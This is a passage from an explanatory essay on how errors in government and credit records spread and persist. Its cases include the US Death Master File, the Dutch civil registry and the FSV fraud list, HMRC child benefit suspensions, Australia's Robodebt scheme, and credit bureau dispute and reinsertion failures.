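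The low error rate can also mislead an official who must decide whether a particular person is an impostor. Take 100,000 death records, of which 220 belong to people who are alive. Suppose, for illustration, that criminals try to use the identities of one in a thousand of those who really died, or about 100 people. If all 220 living people also visit the bank, it will see about 320 customers whom the file lists as dead, and 69 per cent of them will be genuine. A clerk who assumes that such a customer must be an impostor because the file is 99.78 per cent accurate will usually be wrong.

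When the SSA finds a mistake, it removes the death from the Numident, and therefore from the Death Master File, and gives the person a letter to show to other agencies, creditors, mortgage companies and medical providers. The letter is useful because the removal doesn't change the copies that others already hold. Suppose a company loads the whole file in January and adds only the new deaths each month. In February, the SSA withdraws the death of a woman who is alive. The next batch of new deaths doesn't include her name, but it doesn't include people who died in earlier years either, so the company can't tell that anything has changed. To find the correction, it would need a list of withdrawals or would have to compare its whole file with the current one.

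### Corrections without a reason

The audit mainly examined how well SSA staff document their corrections. The auditors identified 24,219 beneficiaries who had at least one incorrect death record between January 2020 and December 2024, and checked a random sample of 175. Staff had followed the rules in 95 cases (54 per cent). In 78 cases (45 per cent), they had corrected the record but not documented why the SSA had recorded the death, why they removed it, or both. For 61 of those 78 people, the screen meant for this evidence had no entry.

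A sample of 175 gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the problem probably affects between 9,000 and 12,600 of the 24,219 people. In the remaining two cases, staff had corrected the death entry but never updated the payment record to reinstate any benefits. Two cases are too few for a good estimate, so the total number of cases like these could be anywhere from a few dozen to close to a thousand.

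An employee who can see that the first report about a person came from a bank that had mixed up two customers will be suspicious when the same bank sends it again. If the reason for the error isn't on file, the second report looks like new information. The auditors also point out that without recorded reasons, the SSA can't work out which sources cause most of its errors.

Some organisations may both supply and import death records, since financial institutions report deaths to the SSA and can also use the file. If a bank marked a customer as dead because of the file and later reported that death back to the SSA, it would create the kind of loop that lets errors persist. The audit contains no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect without documented reasons.

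The SSA policy on living people who appear as deceased doesn't refer staff to the separate policy on correcting and documenting an incorrect death entry. The auditors heard that this explained the gaps, since an employee who reads only the first policy may not know about the documentation.

### A false death entered on purpose

American news organisations reported in April 2025 that the government agency in charge of the death file had deliberately entered more than 6,000 living immigrants in it, to cut them off from work, banking and benefits so that they would leave the country.

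Like a mistyped number, the false deaths went into the SSA's records and from there to the organisations that use the file. A bank that matches its customers against the file has no reason to treat the false deaths differently from other deaths. The planners could count on the effects because honest mistakes had already shown what a false date of death does to somebody's life.

The usual safeguards help little here. A person can normally get a wrong death entry removed by proving that he or she is alive, but in this case the officials already knew. The error statistics may also miss such entries. The figure of 12,504 covers deaths that the SSA has itself determined to be incorrect, so it includes a deliberately false entry only if the agency acknowledges that it is false. The auditors' sample ends in December 2024, before these entries were made, and they describe only two causes of error,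 staff mistakes and wrong reports from outside.

### When every office must use the same register

American banks can decide how much weight to give the Death Master File, but Dutch public bodies must take personal details from the civil registry, as Munnichs and colleagues describe. The registry is one of a group of basic registers that also covers businesses, buildings, vehicles and incomes. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Seen from the perspective of citizens, anti-fraud measures and governance* (2014) summarises an investigation of the whole system, in which auditors concluded that collecting information once and using it many times is both the system's strength and its weakness.

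Dutch News' *Minor government errors have a major impact* reports several cases from the audit. Officials mistakenly registered a family from Woerden as having emigrated, and the family lost various benefits and got into serious financial difficulty. A woman who registered her grandmother's death abroad was herself recorded as dead. A man kept receiving fines for a motorbike that had been stolen from him. The family's record was wrong from the start, the woman's assigned a real death to the wrong person, and the man's was out of date. The auditors chose cases to show what can go wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often such errors happen.

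*Burgers tussen wal en schip* (2015), a Dutch report, lists several sources of errors in the registers: citizens who forget to report a change, officials who make typing mistakes, and foreign names that don't fit the Dutch fields. It also mentions officials who register somebody as "departed, destination unknown" too quickly, or who fail to do so when they should.

In *The digital cage* (2018), Peeters and Widlak use the Dutch civil registry as a case study of what they call administrative exclusion, in which the way an administration works shuts people out of its services. The registry is a master data management system, meaning that it is a source register for many other systems. Following Peeters and Widlak, Nouws and colleagues (2022) define a digital cage as a rigidity in algorithms and information architectures that "results in automation creating its own reality". An office that has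 to use the registry decides whether someone lives in the Netherlands by whether the registry lists a Dutch address for them.

*The Digital Cage* (Widlak, 2018), a talk about a book of the same name, describes a woman called Esther who loses almost everything, from her parking permit to her right to vote, because she is abroad too often for work. Her entry may have been correct under the registry's own rules, but offices use a single residence entry for many different decisions. An office that issues parking permits needs to know who keeps a car in the street, and an election office needs to know who is entitled to vote. If both rely on the same entry, one change to it can decide both matters without either office looking at her situation.

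Mandatory reuse also lets each organisation correctly blame another for a problem. In a 2015–16 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, a member asked about people who had been waiting six to eight months for their benefits. State secretary Eric Wiebes replied that there was nothing wrong with the benefit system. He said that in some cases the civil registry listed someone at an address where they did not live, and that the office counts other residents' incomes when it calculates a benefit. He may have been right, but the applicants were still waiting for their benefits.

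Correcting an entry may not undo its past effects. A tenant complained to the Nationale ombudsman (2017), the Dutch national ombudsman, about her housing benefit. The benefits office held that she was entitled to it only from the day the civil registry recorded that her building had been split into separate homes, although she had lived there for more than three years. If an office uses the date a fact was recorded, as in her case, rather than the date it became true, a correction does not help with the years before it. The Court of Audit also found that corrections could not always be made retroactively.

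### Why no agency sees the whole harm

Widlak's talk also describes Saskia, whose car was stolen. She still has to get it inspected, which she can't do, so the government keeps fining her and she falls into debt. Widlak argues that the design of these systems has made government unable to see the problems it causes. Each office handles the fine or payment in its own file, and nobody has the job of adding them up.

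*Uitwerking casus Nationale ombudsman voor docenten* (2022), teaching material from the Dutch civic education organisation ProDemos, describes a case handled by the national ombudsman. A Mrs M. kept getting vehicle tax bills and parking and traffic fines that she should not have had. The vehicle authority, the tax office and the agency that collects fines told her that they could only cancel the tax and the fines. New demands kept arriving because the underlying record was still there. The cause, false details that somebody had supplied for the vehicle's registration, emerged only when the ombudsman met with all three organisations.

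When the agencies cancelled the fines, they corrected derived records but left the source wrong. Ibrahim had the reverse problem, since removing her from a central database did not guarantee her removal from the lists it supplied. The two faults can look much the same to a citizen, who receives another letter after an official has said that the matter is closed.

According to the Court of Audit, the organisation where an error began cannot always fully resolve the problems, because other organisations already hold the information, and it may be impossible to find out where the error began. The auditors also found few ways to see which organisations had consulted which data, so an office that discovers a mistake may not know whom to warn. Five ministers were responsible for the various registers, and hundreds of other parties were involved. The minister in charge of coordination had no legal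 basis for that role. Audits and reviews rarely checked whether the registers were consistent with one another.

A decade later, similar weaknesses turned up in the justice system. Dutch News' *Hundreds of criminal convictions undermined by admin errors* (2025) reports that the Court of Audit found at least 867 criminal convictions registered under the wrong name, 141 of them for serious violent or sexual offences. Some came from data-entry mistakes and others from identity fraud, which is also how Ron Kowsoleea's name got into police files. An innocent person may acquire a criminal record, and the offender may avoid punishment.

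In 2014 the Netherlands Court of Audit recommended a central desk with the authority to resolve errors across all the basic registers, and suggested giving the national ombudsman specific powers to deal with them. Citizens still had no such desk according to the court's later report, *Citizens and businesses not yet at centre of basic registers* (2019).

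## How does a wrong entry in a benefit or fraud database become a decision?

A fraud database mostly holds suspicions, and it's harder to say when a suspicion is wrong than when an address or a date of death is, which are the kind of checkable facts that a civil registry mostly holds. Suppose a neighbour rings the tax office and claims that Ruth Bakker is hiding income. The office's record of the call is accurate even if the neighbour is lying. The harm comes later, when an official reads the unchanged record as proof that Bakker committed fraud.

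The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, ran a fraud database called Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), roughly "fraud signalling facility", from November 2013 to February 2020. In those years it also paid benefits for rent, healthcare, childcare and raising children, so one organisation collected people's taxes, paid their benefits and recorded its suspicions about both.

### Who was on the list

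Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, found 542,284 entries about at least 244,273 people and some 30,000 business owners. The usual figure of about 270,000 comes from these counts. The Ministerie van Financiën (2021) reported about 240,000 people and 85,000 legal entities to parliament, a higher total because it includes companies.

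People got onto the list in different ways. Some entries came from anonymous tips, and others from councils or the police. Until early 2018, staff also uploaded the results of selection rules that picked out tax returns with unusual deductions, such as those for care costs or gifts. A person could even be on the list because another public body had asked the tax authority for information, perhaps to check a social assistance claim or collect child maintenance. About 1,500 entries concerned victims of fraud.

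An entry alone was weak evidence that someone had cheated. But when an employee added a new one, the software showed how many entries that person's number already had. The reasoning, according to an internal assessment quoted by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, was that one tip counts for nothing but two can be a reason to investigate.

That is sensible if the entries are independent, but some were not. The accounting and consulting firm PwC studied the list's effects for the tax authority. Its report on private taxpayers, *Onderzoek effecten FSV Particulieren* (2021), found 5,608 people whose FSV entry had led to a code for intensive supervision, which then led to a new FSV entry. For each of them, one suspicion had produced two entries. PwC saw no direct effect of these repeat entries, but warned that they could matter where risk models used the data.

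### Suspicions without an ending

The FSV database had fields for recording whether a suspicion had led to a corrected tax return, a fine or a criminal penalty, but staff rarely filled them in. In the directorates for private taxpayers and small businesses, staff registered suspicions and generally did not go back to add what an investigation had found, so a suspicion usually stayed unchanged even if the investigation found no fraud. A later reader could not tell whether a person had been cleared or never investigated.

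Often the reader could not find out where the suspicion came from either. About 100,000 entries came from older applications, and nobody had kept a traceable record of their origin when moving them to FSV. American auditors found the same gap in corrections to death records, but in FSV it affected the accusation itself.

The benefits directorate was more selective. It registered only about a tenth of the reports it received, those its staff thought worth investigating, and it did record some results. But it deleted the entries of only 21 of the 9,084 people it registered between 2014 and 2019, according to PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021).

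PwC examined 450 of these people's files and used them to estimate totals for the whole group. The directorate had concluded that about 5,800 people received a benefit they were not entitled to, or the wrong amount, and that about 1,200 had received the right one. For the other 2,100, PwC could not find a conclusion. The people on the list were therefore far from a random selection, but a wrong payment is not necessarily fraud. Someone whose income rose during the year and who reported it late would also be among the 5,800. In about two-thirds of those 5,800 cases, the file contained no report explaining how the official had reached the conclusion.

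About 400 of the 1,200 people whose benefits were found to be correct stayed on a supervision list. Officials had to check each of their new applications or changes by hand, although software normally processed these almost at once. People put under supervision stayed there for an average of 4.8 years.

### How a tick became proof

An FSV entry had a box labelled "1x1". Ticking it meant that a special team in the collections department should handle the person's debts because of possible fraud. Collections staff took the tick to mean proven fraud, and collections policy was much harsher towards people who had committed fraud. Those people could not get a payment plan based on what they could afford, or a debt settlement in which creditors forgive part of the debt.

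The alternative for a benefit debt was repayment in at most 24 monthly instalments, whatever the person's income. For a debt of €12,000, that meant at least €500 a month. A change from possible to proven fraud could therefore cost a family more than the original mistake in its benefits.

PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV MKB* (2022) added the figures for businesses. The refusal figures below are estimates from samples, and some people may be counted in more than one.

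| Registered group | People or businesses | With the "1x1" tick | Refusals after a tick |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Benefit recipients | 9,084 | 4,108 | About 1,000 did not get a payment plan or debt settlement. |
| Private taxpayers | 114,978 | 45,442 | About 3,900 did not get a debt settlement or remission (cancellation of some or all of a tax debt), although nobody had found intent or gross negligence. About 4,800 met a refusal over a later debt. |
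| Businesses | 55,071 | 4,758 | About 500 met a refusal over a later debt, as did relatives in about 500 cases. |

These numbers don't establish how often a tick caused the refusal that followed it. PwC acknowledges that officials may have had other reasons, but it thought the link among private taxpayers was too strong to be a coincidence, because 3,900 of the roughly 5,000 people who asked for remission or a settlement were refused. That figure would be more convincing alongside the refusal rate for similar debtors who had no tick. Collections staff gave PwC better evidence when they described how they had interpreted the tick.

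The "fraud" box also had more than one meaning. For private taxpayers, staff ticked it when they were investigating possible fraud, while the benefits directorate could use it for cases of intent or gross negligence. More than 4,200 employees across the tax authority could read the entries, but they had no common instruction on which meaning applied.

PwC estimates that the benefits directorate stopped about 250 people's benefits on the day it registered them, without having investigated their cases. PwC considers the root cause of the harm to benefit recipients to be the directorate's inconsistent way of working, with dozens of different routes for handling similar cases, rather than FSV. If that is right, a cleaner database would have prevented the misread ticks but not all of the stopped payments.

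### When nobody sees the original entry

The tax authority also used FSV in RAM, a risk model for businesses. The model used whether a business was on the list, but not why. Closed cases, requests for information and even demonstrably false suspicions counted the same as serious suspicions.

Businesses on the list were almost twice as likely to be audited as comparable businesses that were not (11 per cent against 6 per cent). Some of this difference may be justified, because a list of suspicions should contain more businesses with real problems. PwC could not tell how much, because the tax authority had not properly documented its risk analyses. RAM has since come under investigation too, and Ministerie van Financiën's *Beleidsreactie rapport AP RAM* (2025) accompanied the data protection authority's report on RAM and six similar systems.

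Many employees who worked with FSV information had never heard of FSV. An information desk combined FSV information with other data and passed on the result, so an auditor could carry out an assignment without knowing that it was based partly on an old tip. PwC also found notes in other systems about the FSV entries of about 20,000 listed businesses, and employees could still read these notes after the tax authority had switched FSV off. One regional office was still using FSV information in February 2022, two years after the shutdown.

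PwC also found whole copies of FSV data in shared folders. The private taxpayers directorate had hundreds of files with FSV entries, many of them saved weekly in 2015 and 2016. PwC found more than 25 extracts on the benefits directorate's shared drive, which the directorate had said was clean.

### The fine and the search for outside recipients

In April 2022 the data protection authority fined the finance minister, who is legally responsible for the tax authority, €3.7 million. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022) records that the minister accepted the facts and the violations. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022), breaks the sum into six fines. The largest, €1 million, was for processing the data without a legal basis, and another, €750,000, was for incorrect and outdated information.

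It remained unclear how far the data had spread outside the tax authority. FSV kept no log of who viewed or exported an entry, so investigators had to search mailboxes. Belastingdienst's *Rapportage Meldpunt FSV-Gegevensdeling* (2024) reports 300 emails with information from or about FSV, in which 510 people appeared. The organisations that received the emails checked whether they had acted on the information and found no effects on anyone.

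The tax authority concedes that it can't rule out other disclosures. Its earlier inquiries did not cover telephone calls, for example, because these left no record. In June 2023 it therefore opened a desk where people could report suspected sharing. Of the 506 people who contacted the desk by the end of January 2024, 247 suspected that another organisation had their FSV data. The tax authority found no case where this was true.

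That is less reassuring than it sounds, because only 8 of the 124 cases closed by then involved a person who had gone through the outcome with the tax authority. Privacy law prevented the tax authority from asking the other organisations itself, so each person had to request their own data. Of the closed cases, 58 ended because the person did not file a request and 44 because the person filed one but did not report back. The desk lost contact with the other 14 people.

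The desk did find one unlawful disclosure unrelated to FSV. In 2012, a tax official apparently told an adviser at a charity that one of the adviser's clients was under investigation for fraud. According to the client, the charity then stopped helping. The client's FSV entry dates from a year later, so the tax authority was right not to count this as sharing FSV data. But a suspicion passed on in conversation can also do harm, and a search of mailboxes would not find it.

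The 2024 report also states that FSV caused no wrongful refusals of debt settlements. This is hard to reconcile with PwC's findings, but the statement appears in a discussion of the people who contacted the desk, so it may not apply to everyone on the list.

### Families who seemed not to come home

The British tax authority, HMRC, made a similar assumption in 2025 without any tips or accusations. It suspended child benefit for about 23,500 families because border travel records suggested that they had left the country and not returned. Parents normally lose child benefit if they stay abroad for more than eight weeks.

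HMRC had a record of a departure and no record of a return, but the travel records were incomplete. Some families from Northern Ireland had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, crossing a land border with no routine passport checks. Others had booked a trip and never gone. Both groups appeared in the data to have emigrated.

As with the American death file, most flags can be wrong even when the error rate is low. If a million families travel and come home, but 1% of the returns aren't recorded, 10,000 families will wrongly appear to have emigrated. If another 5,000 really have left, two-thirds of the 15,000 families flagged as emigrants are still in the country.

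HMRC could have caught many of the errors by checking its own payroll records, which show whether a parent is still working in Britain. Instead it stopped the money and asked families to prove they lived there. More than half were still entitled to the benefit. HMRC apologised, brought back the payroll check and began giving people a month to reply before it stopped a payment.

### Robodebt: true records and a false debt

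Complete records would have protected most of the British families, but they would not have been enough in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Robodebt is the popular name for an automated system that the country's welfare department used between 2015 and 2019 to look for overpaid benefits. The department applied a bad rule to records that were often correct.

Australian benefits depended on a recipient's income in each fortnight, which the recipient had to report. The tax office had figures from employers, but these often covered a whole year. If the reported income and the employers' figures did not seem to match and the recipient did not supply more detail, the department divided the annual income equally over the year and treated the result as the recipient's income for each fortnight.

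Suppose Tom earns A$26,000 in the first half of the financial year, or A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. He then loses his job and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting that he has no income. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights and shows A$1,000 in each, including the 13 when he had no job. It looks as though he hid A$13,000 in income from the benefits office while on benefits.

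Suppose Tom's benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce the benefit by A$450, so the department concludes that it overpaid him by that amount in each of 13 fortnights. It sends him a demand for A$5,850, although he owes nothing.

Suppose Jack also earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, but claims benefits during those months and hides his wages. He is entitled to nothing and owes the full A$7,800. The averaging rule gives him a debt of A$5,850 too. It can't separate honest claimants from dishonest ones, because the total for the year doesn't show when somebody earned the money.

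Tom's annual income and benefit claims are both accurate, so checking them would not reveal a mistake. Only payslips for each fortnight would, and the department left him to find them, sometimes for jobs he had held years before. If he missed the letter or no longer had the payslips, the department kept using the average. HMRC also left families to prove that they had come home, but those families knew where they were living, while Tom would have had to reconstruct his old earnings.

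### What reached the debt collectors

Once the department had entered a debt in its accounts, the debt looked like any other. The department could add a 10 per cent penalty, take the money out of a tax refund or pass the case to a private debt collector. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that these collectors earned commission on what they recovered and had little information about how a debt had come about. Some people first learned of their debt from a collector's call or letter.

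A collector who doubted Tom's debt could not have recalculated it. Tom would have had to take his dispute back to the department, while the company went on treating the amount as owed. Similarly, the Dutch collections staff could not have told from a tick whether anyone had proved fraud.

In November 2019, the Federal Court of Australia declared that one such debt had no valid basis, because an average could not show what the woman had earned in a particular fortnight. The government stopped relying on averages alone and later agreed to refund the money. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that. The Royal Commission called the scheme crude, cruel, unfair and illegal.

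## Why do wrong entries stay in credit files, or come back?

Some wrong entries in American credit files survive a dispute, and others disappear and come back. This happens even though the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law from 1970, lets people read their own files, dispute anything they think is wrong and normally get an answer in little more than a month. The law also restricts the return of entries that a dispute has removed. These protections put an American with a false debt in a credit file in a much better position than Rahinah Ibrahim, who needed a lawsuit to learn that a wrongly completed form had put her on the no-fly list.

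### From lender to landlord

Three companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep credit files on most American adults. These credit bureaus get their records from *furnishers*, such as banks, card companies and debt collectors, which usually report on each account once a month. Each account appears in the file as a *tradeline*, an entry with details such as the balance, the payment history and whether the customer is behind. The bureaus sell reports and scores to lenders, landlords and employers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that supervises the credit bureaus, warns that a false entry can keep someone from getting a loan, a home or a job.

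Lenders check a credit bureau to find out what somebody owes, but the bureau's account entry is only a copy of the record held by the company that reported it. If a bank has copied a false date of death from a government file, it can pass that date on to the bureau too.

Checking a credit file can also add to it. When someone applies for credit, the lender's request for the file is recorded as a hard inquiry, which can affect the person's score. Someone who can't get a loan because of a false debt may apply to three more lenders and collect three more inquiries. Deleting the debt doesn't remove the inquiries, because the person really did apply.

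A bad record can prevent people from seeing their own credit files. Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* (2024) calls for a better identity check on the official website for free credit reports, because the current one can require old or incorrect information. Someone who answers correctly may therefore fail.

### Whose account is it?

Before adding a record, a bureau has to work out whose file it belongs in. People move, change their names and mistype their Social Security numbers, so a rule that required every detail to agree would reject many true matches. A looser rule accepts more of them but sometimes creates a mixed file, in which one person's debts appear in another person's file.

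Suppose a bureau accepts any match on full name and date of birth. If 40,000 American adults are named Maria Garcia, and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years (about 21,900 days), each shares both details with an average of 1.8 others, so the rule is nearly useless for telling them apart. For a name with 40 holders, the average is about 0.002, and the rule is fairly safe.

A mixed file combines records from different people, and every account in it may be reported accurately. For example, one Maria Garcia did miss her card payments, so if the bureau asks the card company whether a Maria Garcia with that date of birth missed them, the company will say yes.

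Some commercial databases match records even more loosely. The National Consumer Law Center (2021), an advocacy group, criticised Accurint, a LexisNexis product that the Social Security Administration uses to look for property owned by people who claim benefits. A matching first and last name was enough to put a property in someone's report. The group argues that such matching harms immigrants and people of colour most. Common surnames are a likely reason.

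Stricter matching, which requires more details to agree, could produce more "fragmented" files, in which one person's accounts end up in several places. Inman (2004), a property news service, reported this concern when covering a report to Congress on credit files by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency. A lender who receives only one fragment may miss a large debt or ten years of on-time payments.

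### One dispute, step by step

Suppose Dana Cole owed Northfield Bank $4,000 on a credit card, and the bank agreed in writing to accept $2,500 and forgive the rest. She paid the $2,500. The bank's computer recorded the payment but left the other $1,500 outstanding, and the bank reported that amount to Experian as overdue.

Cole disputes it on Experian's website. The CFPB sued Experian in January 2025, and its *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025) describes how the site handles such disputes, though Experian contests the allegations. The site offers a fixed list of reasons and tells people to choose "Account paid in full" whether they paid everything or settled for less. Experian then converts the choice into a three-digit code and sends it to the furnisher, here the bank. Experian's staff use a specific code for settlements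 when disputes arrive by post or telephone, but online disputes like Cole's get a vaguer code, which means only that the consumer disputes the account's status or history.

By law, the bureau must notify the furnisher within five business days and pass on all relevant information. It sends the notice through e-OSCAR, a web platform that the credit bureaus own jointly. The notice is a one-page form with the customer's identifying details, the account as it currently appears, the code and sometimes a short description. Cole also uploaded her settlement letter. Experian's policy requires staff to attach such documents, but according to the CFPB, they don't always do so.

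An employee at Northfield looks up the account, sees $1,500 outstanding and returns the form with a two-digit code that means the information is accurate. Experian leaves the entry as it is and sends Cole a letter with the result. It normally has 30 days to investigate and another five business days to send the letter. If Northfield had replied that the entry was wrong, or if Experian had been unable to verify it, Experian would have had to correct or delete it.

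The bank in this example answered the question it received, and nobody lied. But information about the settlement, which the dispute was about, may never have reached anyone who could compare it with the account.

The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), which Equifax accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes similar faults in Equifax's procedure. The descriptions on its website covered less than a quarter of the codes available internally. Staff did not review most of the documents people uploaded, although company policy required it. Even when staff reviewed a document, Equifax could reject it for showing only part of an account number. The company did not tell people which documents it would accept.

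Dispute results could also be hard to understand. Some of Equifax's letters said both that the company had verified an item as accurate and that it had deleted the item. Between February 2022 and May 2023, about 250,000 people received letters saying that an investigation was still under way when it had already ended. Someone who gets such a letter can't easily tell whether to dispute again.

### Asking the source of the mistake

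Checking with the furnisher is a reasonable way to find errors introduced after the furnisher sent the record. If a bureau garbled a balance or put an account in the wrong file, the furnisher's data should reveal the mistake. The check is much weaker when the furnisher's data is wrong, because the furnisher compares the copy with the faulty original and finds that they match.

How much a confirmation is worth depends on how often a furnisher would confirm a wrong record. Suppose that furnishers confirm 98 per cent of correct disputed entries and 80 per cent of wrong ones. (Both numbers are invented.) If an entry has an even chance of being right before the check, the probability afterwards is

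$$\frac{0.98}{0.98+0.80}\approx 0.55.$$

The furnisher's reply barely changes the probability that the entry is correct. If the bureau consults a court register that would also confirm 98 per cent of correct entries but only 5 per cent of wrong ones, a confirmation raises that probability to about 95 per cent. The court register is useful because it doesn't get its information from the furnisher.

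Some disputes can be checked against other sources. The CFPB found that Equifax's policies did not provide for staff to look up disputed bankruptcies in the federal courts' online records, which are cheap to search, even when the customer's documents contradicted information from Equifax's outside supplier. The CFPB makes a similar allegation about Experian, and also alleges that Experian ignored evidence in its own files, such as a record that a customer had made a settlement payment.

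Sometimes a furnisher's reply is suspicious even without outside evidence. The CFPB's examples include an overdue balance larger than the total balance, and a customer reported as first falling behind a month after paying off the loan. Experian allegedly accepted such replies or used preset rules to change them until they looked consistent. If a reply is changed, the file ends up with a derived record that neither the customer nor the furnisher supplied.

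The bureaus do have a practical problem with the volume of disputes. Experian typically handles more than a million a month, and Equifax about 765,000. For an ordinary card debt, often only the furnisher and the customer have the payment records. Some people also dispute debts they owe, hoping the furnisher won't reply in time. If the bureaus deleted every disputed entry, lenders would soon have little reason to buy their reports.

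That argument supports asking the furnisher first, but it doesn't justify ignoring a settlement letter or an impossible date. Software could flag a loan listed as going overdue after the borrower had paid it off, and send it to an employee. The CFPB argues that bureaus failed to take such steps even when they were cheap.

### How many files contain errors?

The best national figures come from two FTC studies. In the first, completed in 2012, 1,001 people reviewed 2,968 of their credit reports with a trained helper. The participants were similar to the general public in demographics and credit scores. They disputed any suspected error that might affect their credit standing, and researchers compared the reports from before and after the disputes.

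In an FTC study, one in four participants found an error that might affect their score, and one in five had an error corrected in at least one report after a dispute. Most of the corrections had little effect on what a lender would see. Scores changed for about 13 per cent of participants, and by more than 25 points for 5 per cent. The researchers found that 5 per cent of participants had errors large enough to affect whether they could get credit or on what terms.

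PERC (2017), a research organisation that had done its own accuracy study, emphasises that few errors are serious. Only 2 per cent of the reports in the FTC study, and 1 per cent in PERC's, had score changes of at least 25 points. The FTC's figure of one in 20 is higher mainly because it counts people rather than reports, and most participants had three reports that could contain an error.

The study used the ordinary dispute process to decide what was an error, so a false debt didn't count as a corrected error if the furnisher confirmed it, as Northfield did with Cole's. The study also missed errors that participants didn't notice. But a bureau has to delete anything it can't verify, so some of the "corrected" entries may have been true. The first two problems lower the error count and the third raises it, and the study can't show which effect is larger.

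The second study followed up with people whose disputes had not led to the change they wanted. The FTC announced in 2015 that 84 of the 121 people interviewed still believed at least one disputed item was wrong. The other 37 now accepted that the information was correct. Among the 84, 42 planned to give up, 38 planned to continue, and four were undecided.

Nobody independently checked who was right, so the 84 cases are not proven errors. The law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor objects to the FTC's term "unresolved dispute" because the term suggests that the bureau failed to finish its work, when it may have disagreed with the customer. The blog also reports that 49 of the 121 people did not recall receiving a notice that the item would stay. Some may have forgotten the letter or thrown it away.

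To check whether removed items came back, the FTC's researchers also obtained new reports a year later for 202 people whose files the bureaus had changed. A removed negative item had reappeared for two of them, or about 1 per cent. The FTC called this its "sixth and final" study of national credit report accuracy, and these remain the last national figures of their kind.

### How a deleted debt gets a new name

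The Fair Credit Reporting Act has a specific rule against re-entry, which it calls reinsertion. Once a bureau has deleted an item because it was inaccurate, incomplete or unverifiable, it may put the item back only if the furnisher certifies that the information is complete and accurate. The bureau must tell the consumer within five business days, identify the furnisher and explain the right to add a statement disputing the item. It must also have reasonable procedures to stop deleted items from reappearing. (People who report identity theft can ask for a separate kind of block.)

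The rule works only if the bureau recognises the item when it comes back. Suppose Cole disputes the $1,500 again, and this time Northfield tells Experian to delete the tradeline. The bank's employee fixes the credit report but forgets to correct the bank's own ledger. Six months later Northfield sells a batch of old accounts, including Cole's, to a debt buyer called Harbor Recovery, which reports the debt to Experian.

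| Detail | Deleted tradeline | New tradeline |
|---|---|---|
| Furnisher | Northfield Bank | Harbor Recovery |
| Account number | NB-44719 | HR-20683 |
| Original creditor | Northfield Bank | Northfield Bank |
| First missed payment | May 2024 | May 2024 |
| Balance | $1,500 | $1,500 |

A person who saw the two entries side by side would suspect they described the same debt. The CFPB alleges that Experian's procedures blocked a deleted tradeline only if the same furnisher sent it again. Experian did not compare the original creditor, the date of the first missed payment or the balance, so Cole's debt would look new. She would get no notice, and Harbor Recovery would not have to certify anything.

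Equifax generally blocked a deleted item from returning only if certain fields were identical or nearly so, according to the CFPB, and a debt sale could also defeat that check. Equifax would normally "suppress" a deleted item, hiding it from reports but keeping a trace for comparison. In some cases it erased the item completely, which made it easier for the same mistake to return because there was nothing left to compare a new report with.

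Credit bureaus mix up people's files when their rule for assigning accounts to people is too loose, but they let deleted accounts return when their rule for recognising those accounts is too strict. A bureau can sensibly demand strong evidence before adding a debt to someone's file, and also look more closely at any debt that partly resembles a deleted one. That would sometimes delay recording a genuine second debt to the same creditor.

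Certification would help less than it seems to, because Harbor Recovery bought its information from Northfield. If it checks Cole's balance against that data, it repeats the bank's mistake. The requirement would at least make Harbor Recovery responsible for the claim, and the notice would give Cole a chance to produce her letter before she next applied for a loan.

When a debt does come back, the consumer may have to start again. Equifax had no dispute code for a returned item and treated complaints about one as new disputes. It did not tell the furnisher that the consumer had already won an earlier dispute. It also presumed a dispute was frivolous if the consumer had sent more than two about the same item within 90 days, unless they supplied new information, and Cole's best evidence would still be the old settlement letter.

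### Where the Experian case stands

The CFPB filed a second amended complaint against Experian in August 2025, according to the agency's page on the lawsuit, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*. The complaint keeps the claims about disputes and reinsertion and seeks compensation for consumers, civil penalties and changes to Experian's procedures. Experian had asked the court to throw out the suit, arguing that it came too late and was an "attempt to legislate through enforcement", according to Law360's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Experian Information Solutions, Inc*.

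Most of the rulings so far concern time limits. The judge dismissed some claims in May 2025 and the amended complaint in August, each time allowing the CFPB to file a revised complaint. In October she rejected Experian's argument that an agreement to extend the deadline did not cover the subsidiary the CFPB had sued. Experian filed its answer in November, and in January 2026 the court struck out some of the company's defences and kept others. The two sides are now exchanging evidence, and the court has not decided whether the allegations are true.

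The case has also continued despite a change of policy at the CFPB. In March 2025, the agency asked the court to pause the suit so that its new acting director could review it, but the judge refused. According to *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Goodwin, the CFPB has dropped six other credit reporting enforcement cases but kept this one.

### Is 1 per cent a lot?

The FTC's low figure and the CFPB's claim that Experian routinely fails to prevent reinsertion can both be true if few deleted debts are sold. Even a bureau with no working barrier against sold debts would then see few of them return. Suppose that only 20 of the 202 people had a deleted debt that was sold during the year. Two returns among those 20 would be a rate of 10 per cent. The published results don't include the number of sales, so nobody can calculate the real rate.

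The sample is also small, with two cases in 202, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 3.5 per cent. Researchers checked the files again only once, after a year, and would have missed a debt that returned later or one that returned and disappeared before then. The 202 people also include some whose entries the bureaus corrected rather than deleted, so there may have been nothing to reinsert in their files.

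Even if only a small share of deleted entries return, many people can be affected. Equifax's 765,000 disputes a month come to about 9.2 million a year. If a tenth of them ended in a deletion (a share assumed for illustration) and 1 per cent of the deleted items returned, about 9,200 items would return each year at Equifax alone.

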